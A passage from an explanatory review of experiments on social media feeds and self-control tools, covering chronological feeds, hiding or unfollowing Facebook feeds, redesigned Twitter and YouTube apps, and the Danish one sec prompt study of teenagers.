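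*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) used a simulation of X to estimate the effect of moving every user to a chronological feed. Engagement fell by an average of 1.5 retweets per user, but it rose in about a third of the months simulated. Simulated users could see only popular accounts they had already retweeted, and they spread their attention more evenly among those accounts. The simulation counted retweets, which may not rise and fall with time spent. It also kept people's existing connections fixed, so it too leaves out the possibility that they would follow different accounts.

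### Feeling in control without recommendations

Few of these researchers asked whether people felt more in charge of their use. Zhu and Wang (2026) came closer in *Multimodal perceptual curation for cognitive autonomy in Generation Z decision making*. They studied 200 Chinese undergraduates who used short-video apps for at least an hour a day. Half of the students avoided personalised recommendations for 14 days. On TikTok-like apps they watched only videos from friends and accounts they followed, and on YouTube they used subscriptions and search. They then returned to their normal feeds for a week.

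Students rated their autonomy on a five-point scale, with statements such as one about whether their choices of content expressed who they really were.

| Average autonomy score | Before | Day 7 | Day 14 | Day 21, after a week back on normal feeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided recommendations | 3.65 | 3.28 | 3.92 | 3.72 |
| Carried on as usual | 3.60 | 3.62 | 3.65 | 3.63 |

After one week without recommendations, students felt less autonomous than they had with them, but after two weeks they felt more autonomous. Stopping the experiment after a week would therefore have led to the opposite conclusion. In their daily diaries, average anxiety about having to decide what to watch fell from 3.8 out of 5 in the first week to 2.1 in the second. The share of content they said they had actively looked for rose from about 41% to 75%. Screenshots of their phones' usage records showed no sign of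 a systematic rise in total screen time.

The evidence for this recovery is weak, though the recovery is plausible because finding things to watch is a skill that people can lose and relearn. The researchers paid a bonus to students who followed the rules and excluded those who didn't, and students who hated the experience were more likely to break the rules or quit. Those who stayed knew what the study was about and might have expected to feel freer. The students also turned off autoplay on YouTube, so the format of the feed changed along with its content. A student can also feel that their choices express who they are and still watch for two hours longer than planned.

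### Were the lost minutes wanted?

People may spend less time on a feed because they find it easier to leave or because they find less worth staying for. A regulator who wants to help people control their scrolling would welcome the first and regret the second. As in the two-selves model, researchers can't tell which happened just from the minutes spent.

Suppose a person spends an hour a day on a ranked feed and would afterwards endorse 40 of those minutes but not the other 20. Switching off personalised ranking then cuts their time by 20%, about as much as it did on Facebook. The invented numbers below show two ways this could happen.

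| Invented example | Minutes they would stand by | Minutes they wouldn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked feed | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Chronological feed, easier to leave | 40 | 8 | 48 |
| Chronological feed, less worth seeing | 28 | 20 | 48 |

The person loses only regretted minutes in the middle row, but in the bottom row they lose 12 good minutes and no regretted ones.

The fall in engagement on Facebook does little to settle the argument between the two accounts, because both predict it. Before the results came out, *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* offered the guess that a chronological feed would reduce engagement, reasoning that the platforms had already optimised the existing feed fairly well. Someone who thought the ranking exploited people's weaknesses would have made the same guess.

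Other details help a little more, but they suggest different explanations on different platforms. In India, the shorter time per post suggests that the random feed was worse. On Twitter, the company found that people spent more time with ranking, but a worse chronological feed is a less convincing explanation because users rated the ranked tweets barely higher than the chronological ones. Facebook is harder to judge because the increase in TikTok and YouTube use could come from people who wanted entertainment and no longer found it on their feeds, or from people who habitually filled spare moments and switched to other apps to do it.

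Asking people whether they were satisfied would help but would not be enough, because a feed can be both less enjoyable and easier to control. Similarly, readers in the news-article experiment enjoyed the articles matched to their ideals less but felt better off for having read them. A more direct measure would compare people's use with their own plans. Researchers could ask participants in the morning how long they plan to spend on the app, then log how long they spend. If a chronological feed makes the app easier to leave, people should overshoot their plans by less. If the feed is just less worth seeing, they should plan to spend less time once they are used to it, but overshoot by about as much as before.

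Making a plan could change what people do, so both groups would need to make one. The researchers could ask for plans only on some days to measure how much being asked affects behaviour. Some people would also give virtuous answers in the morning that they didn't really want to follow. To check the plans, the researchers could add a short question at the end of a random sample of visits, asking whether the person wished they had stopped earlier.

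Another approach is to let people try both feeds and then choose one for the following month. Choosing in advance lets them decide on reflection, without being swayed by what is on the screen. Someone who picks the chronological feed even though they spend less time on it probably doesn't miss the lost minutes, whereas someone who would pay to get the ranking back probably does. The choices people had already made on X can't replace this test, because the ranked feed was the default and many users may never have thought about it. Those who had chosen the chronological feed used X slightly more often than the rest, so they were not all trying to use it less. People would also need time to adjust before choosing. The Chinese students, for example, might well have rejected their new feeds on day 7 but kept them on day 14.

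## Experiments that hide or empty the feed

When people spend less time on a chronological or random feed, it is hard to tell whether they found it easier to leave or just duller. Removing the feed altogether is a cruder test. Someone who opens Facebook to message a friend can still send the message, but no longer sees a stream of videos first. If the feed distracts people, they should now do what they came for and leave. The drawback is that removing the feed also removes news people want, such as a cousin's engagement, and they can't search for news they don't know exists.

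### The Oxford experiment

Lyngs and colleagues tried this with 58 Oxford students who felt that Facebook often distracted them. They randomly assigned the students to three versions of the site on their laptops. One version hid the news feed and left messages, groups, events and profiles in place. Another added goal reminders adapted from the Focusbook extension. When a student opened Facebook, a box prompted the student to type the reason. One to three minutes later, a banner displayed that reason and slowly spread across the screen until the student pressed a snooze button. The control group got only the white background described earlier.

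Both active versions came from tools that people already used. The researchers chose Focusbook because it had the most users of any Facebook extension that didn't block or remove anything, and they replaced its more disapproving prompts with neutral ones. They didn't record what students typed, so that students wouldn't censor themselves. In interviews, most students said they had written short notes such as "reply to messages", and some admitted to typing nonsense when the box annoyed them.

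The experiment ran for six weeks, with Facebook changed only during the middle two. A browser extension logged visits, scrolling and likes throughout. Students filled in a survey after each two-week period, and the researchers interviewed them at the end. The changes didn't work for eight students, in some cases because Windows security settings prompted them to turn the extensions off. One student deactivated his Facebook account partway through, and two deleted the logging extension and its records. That left each group with usable logs from 14 to 17 students and surveys from 15 to 19.

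The table compares the first fortnight with the second. The figures for daily time, visits and likes are medians, so they describe the middle student in each group.

| Logged on the laptop | Goal reminders | Hidden feed |
|---|---|---|
| Time per day | 27 min 14 s → 15 min 5 s | No significant change |
| Visits per day | 29.4 → 10.6 | No significant change |
| Length of a visit | 1 min 25 s → 1 min 15 s (not quite significant) | 1 min 12 s → 56 s |
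| Scrolling | Down 42% | Down 73% |
| Likes given | No significant change | 16 → 7 |

Goal reminders mainly reduced how often students opened the site. Students visited about a third as often as before and spent a little over half as much time there. They said that having to give a reason made them notice when they didn't have one. In the surveys, they reported passively browsing the feed less but liking and commenting on posts about as much as before, so the reminders seem to have cut idle scrolling in particular.

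Students with a hidden feed opened Facebook about as often but left sooner, so they probably spent somewhat less time on the site overall. With only 14 people, the study was too small to confirm this. The 73% drop in scrolling mostly confirms that the extension worked, because it removed the main thing to scroll, although Lyngs and colleagues point out that students could still scroll on every other page. Some students also put their time to other uses. One still spent a lot of time on Facebook, but spent it messaging people.

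### Easier to stay on task, but at a cost

Students in both active groups said it had become easier to stick to what they had come to do, and nobody in the control group said this. The reminders helped students who had already started to drift, and one student said they snapped you out of a "trance". Hiding the feed made students less likely to start drifting. One student described looking at the empty page, wondering what they had wanted, and then contacting the person they had come to contact. Both accounts fit the dual systems theory.

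The survey results were less encouraging. *A Controlled Study of Interventions for Self-Control on Facebook* reports that students in the two active groups were about evenly split on whether the changes had made them feel more or less in control. The interviews suggest that irritation was the reason. Goal reminders annoyed students, chiefly because the box appeared whatever they had come to do, so someone who urgently needed to message a friend had to explain why first. Several students said they spent less time on Facebook partly because the tool irritated or stressed them, which is a poor way to gain control. In a small example of backfire, one student sometimes stayed on the site "just out of spite". She thought she would have reacted differently if she had written the reminders herself.

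Hiding the feed left some students with a fear of missing out, the worry that others are sharing news or experiences one isn't seeing. The worry had some basis, as one student explained that much of their contact with friends on Facebook began with something they had seen in the feed. The student could still message friends, but had fewer prompts to do so.

Students could get round both tools by picking up their phones. In the goal-reminder group, 86% said the changes had affected how they used Facebook on their phone compared with their laptop, as did 57% of the hidden-feed group and 6% of the control group. The researchers didn't log phone use, so an unknown part of the fall in laptop time may have moved to phones. Some students found it reasonable to keep the laptop for work and have the feed available elsewhere. Getting out a phone took more effort than opening a new tab. One student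 said they were more focused on the phone because they were looking for particular things they had missed.

Some effects lasted after Facebook went back to normal. Students who had used goal reminders still made only 9.8 visits a day, and some said they had got into the habit of asking themselves why they were opening the site. The hidden-feed group reported less passive browsing than at the start, and a few students found the feed less interesting when it returned. But the logs covered only the next two weeks, which is too short to tell whether the habit lasted through the term.

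The results also call for caution because Lyngs and colleagues compared each group with its own baseline and didn't test directly whether one group changed more than another. The control group's laptop use barely changed, which makes exams or holidays an unlikely explanation for the falls in the other groups. But a significant change in one group and an insignificant change in another do not prove that the groups differ. For the same reason, these results can't establish that goal reminders reduce time more than hiding the feed does. The fall in overuse scores mentioned earlier isn't evidence for either tool, because the control group's scores fell by about as much.

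The researchers also tested many outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the tool did nothing, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Twenty tests of a useless tool would produce about one "significant" result by luck. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which for ten tests gives a threshold of 0.005. At that threshold, the falls in scrolling and likes with a hidden feed would still be significant (p = 0.001 and 0.002), but the falls in time and visits with goal reminders would not (both p = 0.01). Lyngs and colleagues present the study as exploratory and call for larger experiments to check its results.

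They nevertheless expected hiding the feed to work better for most people. A reminder helps only if the person cares more at that moment about the goal than about the video on the screen. That takes motivation, which tends to be low when people are bored, and boredom was one of the reasons students gave for opening Facebook. The Todobook extension combines the two approaches by replacing the feed with the user's to-do list.

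### Unfollowing everyone

More than half of the Oxford students said the news feed didn't give them what they wanted. One suggested a feed that starts blank, where users add only the people they want to see. In *Starving the Newsfeed for Social Media Detox*, Purohit, Bergram and colleagues (2023) tested a very similar idea, using a method that also worked on phones.

An extension that hides the feed stops the browser from displaying part of the page Facebook sends. It doesn't change the user's account, so the Facebook app on their phone still shows the full feed. Unfollowing a friend, page or group does change the account, so it takes effect wherever the user logs in. Someone who unfollows a friend stays connected to them and can still visit their profile, but no longer sees the friend's posts in the feed. Someone who unfollows everybody sees little in the feed except adverts.

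Hardly anyone would unfollow everything by hand, because Facebook users follow more than 300 friends, pages and groups on average and have to unfollow them one at a time. The extension that Purohit and colleagues used fetched the user's list and sent Facebook a separate request to unfollow each one. Unfollowing 300 took between 5 and 15 minutes.

The researchers randomly assigned American Facebook users who had an iPhone and used Chrome to three groups. A control group kept their normal feeds. For a "strict" group, the extension unfollowed everything and reversed any new follows. A "self-regulated" group also started with an empty feed but could refollow whomever they liked. The extension ran for two weeks after a week of normal use. Because unfollowing could take several days for people who rarely opened Facebook, the researchers compared the first week with only the last one. They logged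 time in Chrome and, through an iPhone automation, in the Facebook app, which filled the largest gap in the Oxford logs.

The strict version cut time on Facebook by 64% and the self-regulated version by 39%, while the control group's time hardly changed. These estimates come from 134 people and are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of effects reasonably compatible with the data, run from 44% to 77% for the strict version and from 7% to 62% for the self-regulated one. The strict version therefore fairly clearly reduced use by a considerable amount, but the size of the self-regulated version's effect is less certain.

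Many of the feeds were not empty. Among people whose lists the researchers could check, the median fall in followed friends, pages and groups was 83% in the strict group and 77% in the self-regulated group. Both groups therefore kept a similarly small share of their original lists, although data are missing for about two-fifths of the strict group and half of the self-regulated group. If the difference in time spent between the groups is real, the number of accounts they followed can't easily explain it. People in the self-regulated group may have refollowed the few friends and groups they cared about most, which would give them more reason to visit, but the researchers did not record which ones they refollowed.

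Of the 296 people who installed the extension, 256 finished the final survey but only 138 supplied valid records from their phones. The losses were similar across the groups, so they probably didn't cause the difference in time. Everyone had also agreed in advance that the study might unfollow all their contacts, and people who would refuse this might respond differently.

Purohit and colleagues expected the tool to do less for compulsive users (those who scored high on a questionnaire about being unable to limit their use), because strong habits might bring them back to Facebook whatever was in the feed. They found no significant difference between more and less compulsive users, but they could have missed one, because detecting a difference between types of user takes far more people than detecting an overall effect. For someone moderately above average in compulsive use (by one standard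 deviation), the best estimate is that the strict version cut time on Facebook by about half, though the data also fit a cut of only a fifth.

### Missing a memorial service

The strict group's time on Facebook fell the most, and its members were also the unhappiest about it. When the researchers asked everyone for comments on the tool, 56% of the strict group expressed annoyance, boredom, fear of missing out or other negative feelings, compared with 21% of the self-regulated group and 23% of the control group. Fear of missing out came up about twice as often in the strict group as in either of the others.

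Some people's problems went beyond fear. One person missed a friend's memorial service because they never saw the posts about her death. Another, who was trying to sell things in Facebook groups, had to search for every reply. Others worried that they would seem to be ignoring their friends. A log of time spent wouldn't show these problems, or would make them look like part of the benefit.

Other comments in the strict group were enthusiastic. People noticed how often they reached for Facebook when they were bored, and a few concluded that they didn't need it at all. In the self-regulated group, one person realised while choosing whom to refollow that there were many people they didn't care to follow, and felt no guilt about leaving them out, since Facebook doesn't notify people when someone unfollows them.

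Some people in the control group said that they were seeing fewer posts or felt they were missing out, although the extension had not changed their feeds. They knew what the study was about and apparently imagined these changes. Expectation may also have influenced the comments in the other groups, but it can hardly explain why the strict group complained much more often, since the control group had similar expectations.

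The results for the self-regulated version are more hopeful, because people used Facebook less and complained no more than people whose feeds were untouched, but they don't show that people's use matched their intentions better. The study had no scale for perceived control. People in the self-regulated group mentioned a sense of control more often than those in the strict group, but the differences between groups were not significant. The study also measured only time on Facebook, so people could have switched to Instagram or TikTok.

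### How Facebook responded

The extension was a modified version of Unfollow Everything, which the British developer Louis Barclay had released in July 2020. Thousands of people had used it to empty their feeds. Barclay co-authored the study and had an interest in the tool succeeding, though random assignment and logged time limit how much that could affect the main result.

The researchers collected their data in June 2021. In July, Facebook's lawyers sent Barclay a letter objecting to "mass following and unfollowing" and to automated access to the site, according to Innovation Village's *Facebook Bans Developer Louis Barclay Behind Unfollow Everything Tool*. The company also permanently disabled his Facebook and Instagram accounts and demanded that he never again make a tool that interacts with its services, as Barclay recounts in the Knight Institute's *Facebook Banned Me for Life Because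 I Help People Use It Less*. He withdrew the extension because he could have had to pay Facebook's costs if he lost a case in a British court. As a result, the researchers could no longer use it for further studies.

In May 2024, Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, sued Meta over a planned successor, Unfollow Everything 2.0. A lifetime ban and a legal threat had ended the first version, and Fortune (2024) expected Meta to object to the second too. Zuckerman wanted a ruling before releasing it, so he asked a federal court to declare that part of Section 230, an American internet law, would protect him from claims of breach of contract and unlawful computer access (Corley, 2024, *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc*).

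Judge Corley dismissed the case that November because Zuckerman had not yet built the extension, so any harm to him was too uncertain for the court to consider, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Beats Immunity Suit From Maker of Facebook ‘Unfollow’ Tool* (2024). The dismissal was without prejudice, so Zuckerman can sue again, though the Knight Institute's *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms* lists the case as concluded. Because the court never decided whether such a tool is lawful, anyone who repeats the experiment without Meta's agreement takes on much the same legal risk as Barclay did.

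### Redesigning Twitter from within

Removing a whole feed is unnecessary if only parts of it cause trouble. For *Monitoring Screen Time or Redesigning It* (2022), Zhang, Lukoff and colleagues built Chirp, a phone app for reading Twitter, to compare two kinds of help. The first kind changed the feed itself and included filters for retweets and replies, separate lists for different interests, a block on recommended tweets, and a "You're all caught up" message when the user had seen everything new. The second kind left the feed alone and consisted of a page of usage statistics and a pop-up suggesting that the user close the app.

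The analysis covered 31 people, each of whom used four versions of Chirp for a week: one with the feed changes, one with the statistics and pop-up, one with both and one with neither. The order varied from person to person. After three minutes of use, and every fifteen minutes after that, the app asked people how much in control they felt.

People felt slightly but significantly more in control when Chirp had the feed changes. The statistics and pop-up made no significant difference. Time spent did not differ significantly between any of the versions, but most people had not wanted to cut down. Six of the 31 had said beforehand that they wanted to use Twitter less, six wanted to use it more, and the rest were content with the amount.

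Total time on Twitter would not have shown how people's use changed. People spent significantly less time looking at tweets they had already seen when the app told them they had caught up. With lists, some said they sifted less and read more of what they cared about. One person might use Twitter more as a result and another less, but both could stop when they were no longer getting anything out of it. In the two-selves model, the caught-up message works like an item that doesn't appeal to System 1, and gives System 2 a chance to decide whether to leave.

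The people in the experiment were unusually committed. Of the 43 who completed the four weeks, the researchers excluded 12 who had hardly used the app, so we can learn little from the results about people who tried it and went back to ordinary Twitter. People rated the lists highest, but the experiment tested the feed changes together and can't isolate the effect of each one. Opinions on recommended tweets were mixed, and Chirp's were a poor imitation of Twitter's personalised recommendations because Twitter didn't let outside developers use them.

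### YouTube with and without recommendations

YouTube users have similar complaints. *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 120 Americans, who mostly blamed autoplay and recommendations for making them feel less in control and said that search and playlists helped. They also wanted different things depending on why they had opened YouTube. For example, someone who needs to mend a flat tyre wants a search box, but may be glad of suggestions when relaxing after dinner.

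In *SwitchTube*, Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023) tested this with an Android app that played YouTube videos. They first asked 606 users what they would like to change about their own viewing. Only 37% of the goals were about spending less time. About half were about content, such as watching more educational videos or fewer meaningless ones, and the time limits built into phones don't help with those goals.

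From this group, 46 people who wanted more control used each of three versions of the app for a week. "Explore" opened on an endless page of recommendations, played the next video automatically and listed related videos under each one. "Focus" opened on a search box, hid recommendations unless people turned them on, and had no autoplay or related videos. "Switch" let people move between the two at any time. The figures are medians.

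| One week of use | Explore | Focus | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes in the app | 117 | 145 | 107 |
| Videos started | 16.5 | 11 | 11 |
| Minutes per video | 6.6 | 10.6 | 9.1 |
| Felt control (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 |

People felt more in control when the recommendations were hidden, but they didn't spend less time in the app. If anything, they spent more, which surprised the researchers. They started fewer videos and watched each one longer, perhaps because they had searched for something they wanted. One participant who had wandered from a relaxation video to a celebrity cooking contest in Explore used Focus to find two morning yoga sessions. A company that compared the two versions by viewing time alone could conclude that hiding recommendations had made the app more compelling.

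The table exaggerates how well this would work on YouTube itself. The researchers deliberately made Explore worse than YouTube by adding the word "viral" to every search, so that tempting but less relevant videos would appear. Part of the gain in control may therefore come from search results that matched what people had typed. Explore recommended the most popular videos in the United States because YouTube would not release personal recommendations. The team also had to pay for a different search service because YouTube's daily quota for developers was too small. The time figures are only descriptive, and the study required at least half an hour of use a week. Participants probably watched far more on ordinary YouTube, where an opposite change in viewing time could have cancelled out the change in the study.

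The Switch version tested a common worry about self-control tools, that people will turn them off as soon as they feel tempted. Participants switched a median of 8.5 times in the week, but they rarely described it as giving in. Many began in Focus, found the video they wanted, and turned on recommendations afterwards. One learned from using Focus that autoplay had kept them watching much more than they had realised. Switch scored highest for control, though its lead over Focus was not statistically significant. Participants also always used Switch last, after they had had two weeks to learn how each version suited them.

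Users can go further and write the rules of the feed. In a test of *PILOT* (2025), all seven participants said they felt more agency over a feed they had edited themselves than over their usual ones. They found filters more satisfying than ranking weights, because a filter visibly removes posts while a change in weights only reorders them. The test was a single short session, so it didn't show whether people would keep adjusting their feeds when tired. One participant said they often used social media to relax and wouldn't want to think about settings then.

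### Hiding, emptying or refilling

The two Facebook studies tested three ways of dealing with a whole feed, which differ in what they leave behind.

| | Hiding the feed | Emptying it | Letting users refill it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it works | One browser | All devices | All devices |
| Posts left in the feed | None | Mostly adverts | Chosen accounts and adverts |
| Logged time on Facebook | No significant change (laptop only) | Down 64% | Down 39% |
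| Complaints | Some fear of missing out | More than twice the control group's rate | About the same as the control group |

The table doesn't show that emptying a feed works better than hiding it. Purohit and colleagues studied about three times as many people per group, so they could detect effects that the Oxford study would have missed. The Oxford students also still had a complete feed on their phones, which made it easier to do without one on their laptops and may be why their complaints were milder. Unfollowing everything empties the feed on both devices. That suits someone who wants to stop scrolling everywhere, but it is excessive for someone who only wants to finish an essay. A student can hide the feed during exams and have it back unchanged afterwards.

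Refilling seems the best compromise on this evidence. People choose whom to follow before they see the posts, and they reach the end of the feed sooner because there is less to scroll through. One participant complained of repeatedly seeing the same posts, which is tedious but makes it easier to leave. However, Facebook still ranks the smaller pool of posts by engagement, and someone who refollows three hundred accounts will have as much to scroll through as before.

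Partial removal is harder in phone apps, but some researchers have built tools that limit a single feature, such as scrolling the feed. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret* (2024) cites a finding that such limits reduced passive use more than limits on the whole app did. Short videos often sit in the same app as messages or search, so a tool like this could in principle remove the videos from Instagram and keep the conversations.

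Unfollowing everyone empties a feed only if the posts come from accounts the user follows, as most did on Facebook in 2021. It would do much less on TikTok, where the main feed consists largely of recommended videos, or on X, which also draws heavily on accounts the user doesn't follow. Facebook was also planning to show more posts from unconnected accounts by the time Purohit and colleagues published their results. On such feeds, recommendations could replace the posts removed by unfollowing.

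## Experiments with goal prompts, time estimates and forced pauses

Unlike unfollowing, a prompt that appears when someone opens an app doesn't depend on where the posts come from, so it can be used on TikTok as easily as on Facebook. It also suits phones, because it only has to appear when the user taps the app's icon. Depending on the prompt, the user has to say why they are opening the app, say how long they plan to stay, or wait a few seconds before the feed appears unchanged.

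According to the dual systems account, a prompt at this point interrupts a habit after the cue has triggered it but before the first post appears, which gives System 2 a chance to override it. Other prompts appear while the user is scrolling and may no longer have the goal in working memory.

### Three prompts on Danish teenagers' phones

The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) reports an experiment with 269 iPhone users aged 13 to 17, about 70% of them girls. Participants installed a version of one sec, an app that interrupts users when they open a social media app and logs when each visit starts and ends. For the first two weeks, it only logged visits. Participants spent an average of 3 hours and 19 minutes a day on social media, and the typical participant opened a social media app 50 times a day.

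For the next four weeks, each participant got one of three kinds of prompt, chosen at random. At every fifth opening of the app, the Reflection group had to tap one of 13 reasons for opening it and one of 12 feelings to describe their mood. The Planning group had to set how long they intended to stay at every opening, on a slider from one to 45 minutes. When the time ran out, a reminder asked whether they wanted to stop. To carry on, they had to do a small task, such as tracing a pattern with a finger, and set a new time.

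Each time people in the Waiting group opened an app, they watched a six-second animation that told them to take a deep breath. They then saw how many times they had opened that app in the last 24 hours and were asked whether they still wanted to go in. All three prompts let people either turn back or continue. Anyone who returned to an app within a minute of leaving it got no new prompt.

| Change from the first two weeks | Reflection | Planning | Waiting |
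|---|---|---|---|
| Daily time on social media | Down 7% (not significant) | Down 31% | Down 36% |
| Visits per day | Down 11% | Down 38% | Down 59% |
| Average length of a visit | No significant change | Up 27% | Up 40% |
| Prompts at which people turned back | 14% | 23% | 28% |

For someone who spends three hours a day on social media, these reductions equal 56 minutes a day with planning and 65 with waiting. Use dropped as soon as the prompts began and stayed down for the four weeks. During school hours, both groups cut their use by about 19 minutes, or 40%. The gap between the last use at night and the first in the morning grew by about 15 minutes. The authority calls this "potential sleep", since teenagers may spend the extra time on something else, such as watching a film.

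A preprint on the same experiment, *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence*, reports slightly larger falls of 34% and 38%, but both sets of figures show daily use falling by about a third.

### A comparison without an untreated group

Every group got a prompt, and the percentages in the table compare each group with its own first two weeks, so they may include changes that the prompts didn't cause.

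The randomised comparison is between the groups. The authority's model works with logarithms, so that effects add up and an exponential turns the sum back into a percentage. In the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's technical appendix, the Reflection group's own change is −0.073 and the Planning group's extra change is −0.295. The reported fall of 31% combines them:

e^(−0.073 − 0.295) = e^(−0.368) ≈ 0.69

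The extra change alone gives e^(−0.295) ≈ 0.74, so Planning cut use by about 26% relative to Reflection. The same calculation for Waiting gives a cut of about 31% (e^(−0.376) ≈ 0.69). These estimates are a little smaller than the published ones but more reliable, because they compare randomly assigned groups. If the reflection questions themselves reduced use, the effects compared with no prompt would be larger.

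The questions probably had little direct effect. People in the Reflection group turned back at 14% of their prompts, and only every fifth opening triggered a prompt, so turning back could account for a fall of about 3% in visits, but visits fell by 11%. The rest of the fall might come from people becoming more aware of their habit, but it might equally come from being in a study.

The app logged only the social media apps that participants had connected to it, and the authority couldn't check whether they had left any out. The app also didn't record games, streaming or computer use, so participants may have spent some of the saved hour on those instead.

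### Fewer visits, longer visits

Users have to wait once per visit, however long they stay, so the simplest way to wait less is to visit less often and stay longer. The Waiting group's figures show that pattern, but they are not quite consistent. If visits fell to 41% of their earlier number and each became 40% longer, total time should have fallen to 57% of its earlier level (0.41 × 1.40 ≈ 0.57), a drop of 43% rather than the reported 36%.

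For one person on one day, time equals the number of visits multiplied by their average length. But the authority estimated time, visits and length in three separate models, each with its own gradual trend over the six weeks. To smooth out unusual days, it used three-day averages for time and length but three-day medians for visits. The length model also gave a day with five visits as much weight as a day with eighty. This is probably why multiplying the estimates for visits and length doesn't give the estimate for time.

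In the Planning group, multiplying instead gives a smaller fall than the model for time, 21% (0.62 × 1.27 ≈ 0.79) compared with 31%. The authority modelled total time directly, so its figures of 31% and 36% are the ones to use.

The rise in visit length is also smaller in the raw averages than in the models. On average, visits became 60 seconds (24%) longer with waiting and 14 seconds (6%) longer with planning. The models show larger rises because they separate the jump when the prompts began from a trend towards shorter visits.

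The average visit can get longer even if no one stays longer. Suppose a girl opens Snapchat eight times for a minute each and TikTok twice for eleven minutes each. Her ten visits total 30 minutes and average three. If the wait stops her from making six of the quick checks, she makes four visits totalling 24 minutes. Her average doubles to six minutes, although the remaining visits are the same length as before.

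The published averages don't show whether visits got longer because reflexive checks disappeared or because people saved up their scrolling for one long session. The difference matters for self-control because prompts are meant to reduce reflexive checks, while a longer session may be harder to leave. In the Waiting group, the average TikTok visit grew by 84 seconds, but time on TikTok still fell by 42%, so any longer sessions didn't cancel out the visits that disappeared.

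### Who cut down most

The authority reports that heavy users responded most. With waiting, people who had been spending 4 hours and 20 minutes a day cut their time by 42%, while light users cut theirs by 30%. With planning, heavy users cut their time by 37% and light users by 25%.

Much of this difference may be due to regression to the mean. Someone who used social media unusually heavily in one fortnight will tend to use it less in the next, whatever the prompt. In the Reflection group, where the prompt barely worked, heavy users still cut their time by 13% and light users increased theirs by 2%. That gap of 15 percentage points is at least as wide as the gaps in the other two groups. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that waiting or planning reduces heavy users' time by a larger percentage than light users', although the same percentage cut saves heavy users more minutes.

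The results for self-control and "social media addiction", which participants rated in questionnaires beforehand, are more convincing because the Reflection group showed no such pattern.

| Fall in daily time | Planning | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Low self-control | 36% | 32% |
| High self-control | 25% | 39% |
| Low addiction score | 23% | No significant difference by score |
| High addiction score | 38% | No significant difference by score |

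Planning worked best for people who struggled most with self-control, while waiting worked slightly better for those with good self-control. One sentence in the authority's summary reverses the second result, but its regression table shows it clearly. The difference is possibly because waiting only gives people a chance to reconsider, which helps those who are already good at using one. Planning also brings a reminder later, when people with poor self-control are most likely to need it. The authority didn't test this explanation.

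### Less use without more felt control

Participants answered the same survey before and after the experiment. No group showed a significant change in sense of control, satisfaction with their social media use, well-being, connection to friends or fear of missing out.

Teenagers gave up about an hour a day without feeling noticeably worse off in satisfaction or friendship, which suggests that they didn't value much of that hour. But only 208 of the 269 answered the second survey, and the groups were too small to rule out modest harm.

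Participants didn't feel more in control, although they might be expected to if the lost hour was unwanted. The only significant change was a slight fall in the Waiting group's sense of overusing social media. With 18 comparisons (six measures in three groups), chance alone would produce about one such result. Participants may also have become more aware of the problem as they got better at dealing with it, since the app showed the Waiting group many times a day how often they had already opened TikTok.

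Individual comments were more positive than the survey scores. They illustrate how a prompt can help but don't measure how often it does. One teenager in the Waiting group said they had learned to notice when they were opening an app to procrastinate or out of boredom. Another, in the Planning group, said they had spent more time with friends.

### The question, the wait and the way out

The three Danish prompts differed in several ways. The wait came with a count of recent visits, the time estimate came with a later reminder, and the reflection questions appeared a fifth as often. The experiment can therefore rank the prompts as a whole, but it can't separate the effects of their individual features.

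Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023), in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, tried to separate the effects of the app's three features. The usual version combines a message that encourages people to think, a short wait and an option not to open the chosen app. The researchers first followed 280 users for six weeks. Users decided not to continue at 36% of prompts, and by the end they were trying to open the chosen apps 37% less often than in the first week. Together, the two changes cut actual openings by 57%.

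The 37% is measured against users' own first week, when one sec was already running, so it may include a loss of interest that would have happened anyway. Riedel also developed the app. Both he and Grüning worked with the authority on the Danish experiment, so the two studies are not fully independent.

Grüning and colleagues ran an online experiment in which 500 people could watch clips from social media, to test the separate effects of a wait, a message and the option to turn down a clip. The option reduced viewing most. The wait also reduced it, but the message had no effect.

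Anybody can close an app at any time, but without the prompt, a tap on the icon leads straight to the feed, and leaving takes a further decision. When the prompt offers an option to leave, going in and turning back are equally easy, so neither happens automatically. The Danish wait fits this explanation because the button for turning back appeared only after the six seconds were up, so people who used it had already sat through the wait and could not avoid it by leaving.

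Turning back explains only part of the drop in visits in both studies. The Danish teenagers turned back 28% of the time, which alone would have cut visits by 28%. Visits fell by 59%, so attempts to open the apps must have fallen too, by roughly 43% (0.41 ÷ 0.72 ≈ 0.57). The preprint also reports fewer attempts. The habit may have weakened once a tap no longer brought an instant reward, or people may just have learned to avoid a nuisance. If the habit had weakened, attempts should stay low after the prompts stop, but the Danish logs ended while the prompts were still running.

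The evidence on asking people for their reasons is mixed. Even when the Danish reflection questions appeared, people turned back only half as often as they did after a wait, so the questions' low frequency can't fully explain the weak result. Yet the Oxford students who had to type a reason for opening Facebook made about a third as many visits as before. Typing takes longer than tapping a picture, so the box may have worked partly by slowing them down. Participants in an online experiment about video clips also have no purpose of their own, such as messaging a friend, for a prompt to remind them of, so a thoughtful prompt is less useful there.

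SciLogs' *How to stop overusing your phone* describes a test of an app called MindPhone, which asked 28 people a question every time they unlocked their phones over two weeks. The question was either why they wanted to use the phone or what they wanted to do afterwards, and people either typed an answer or just thought of one. *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* (Mertens, Brockmeier and colleagues, 2026) reports that MindPhone made people more aware of their use and reduced habitual use. A test of 28 people is weak evidence against the larger studies, but it does suggest that a question can work if people see it every time.

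On balance, the best-supported explanation is that these prompts work by letting people choose whether to continue or turn back, and that the wait adds to the effect. A proper test would give one group only the question, another only the wait and a third only the choice each time they opened the app on their own phones, and would give a fourth group no prompt.

### Reminders in the middle of scrolling

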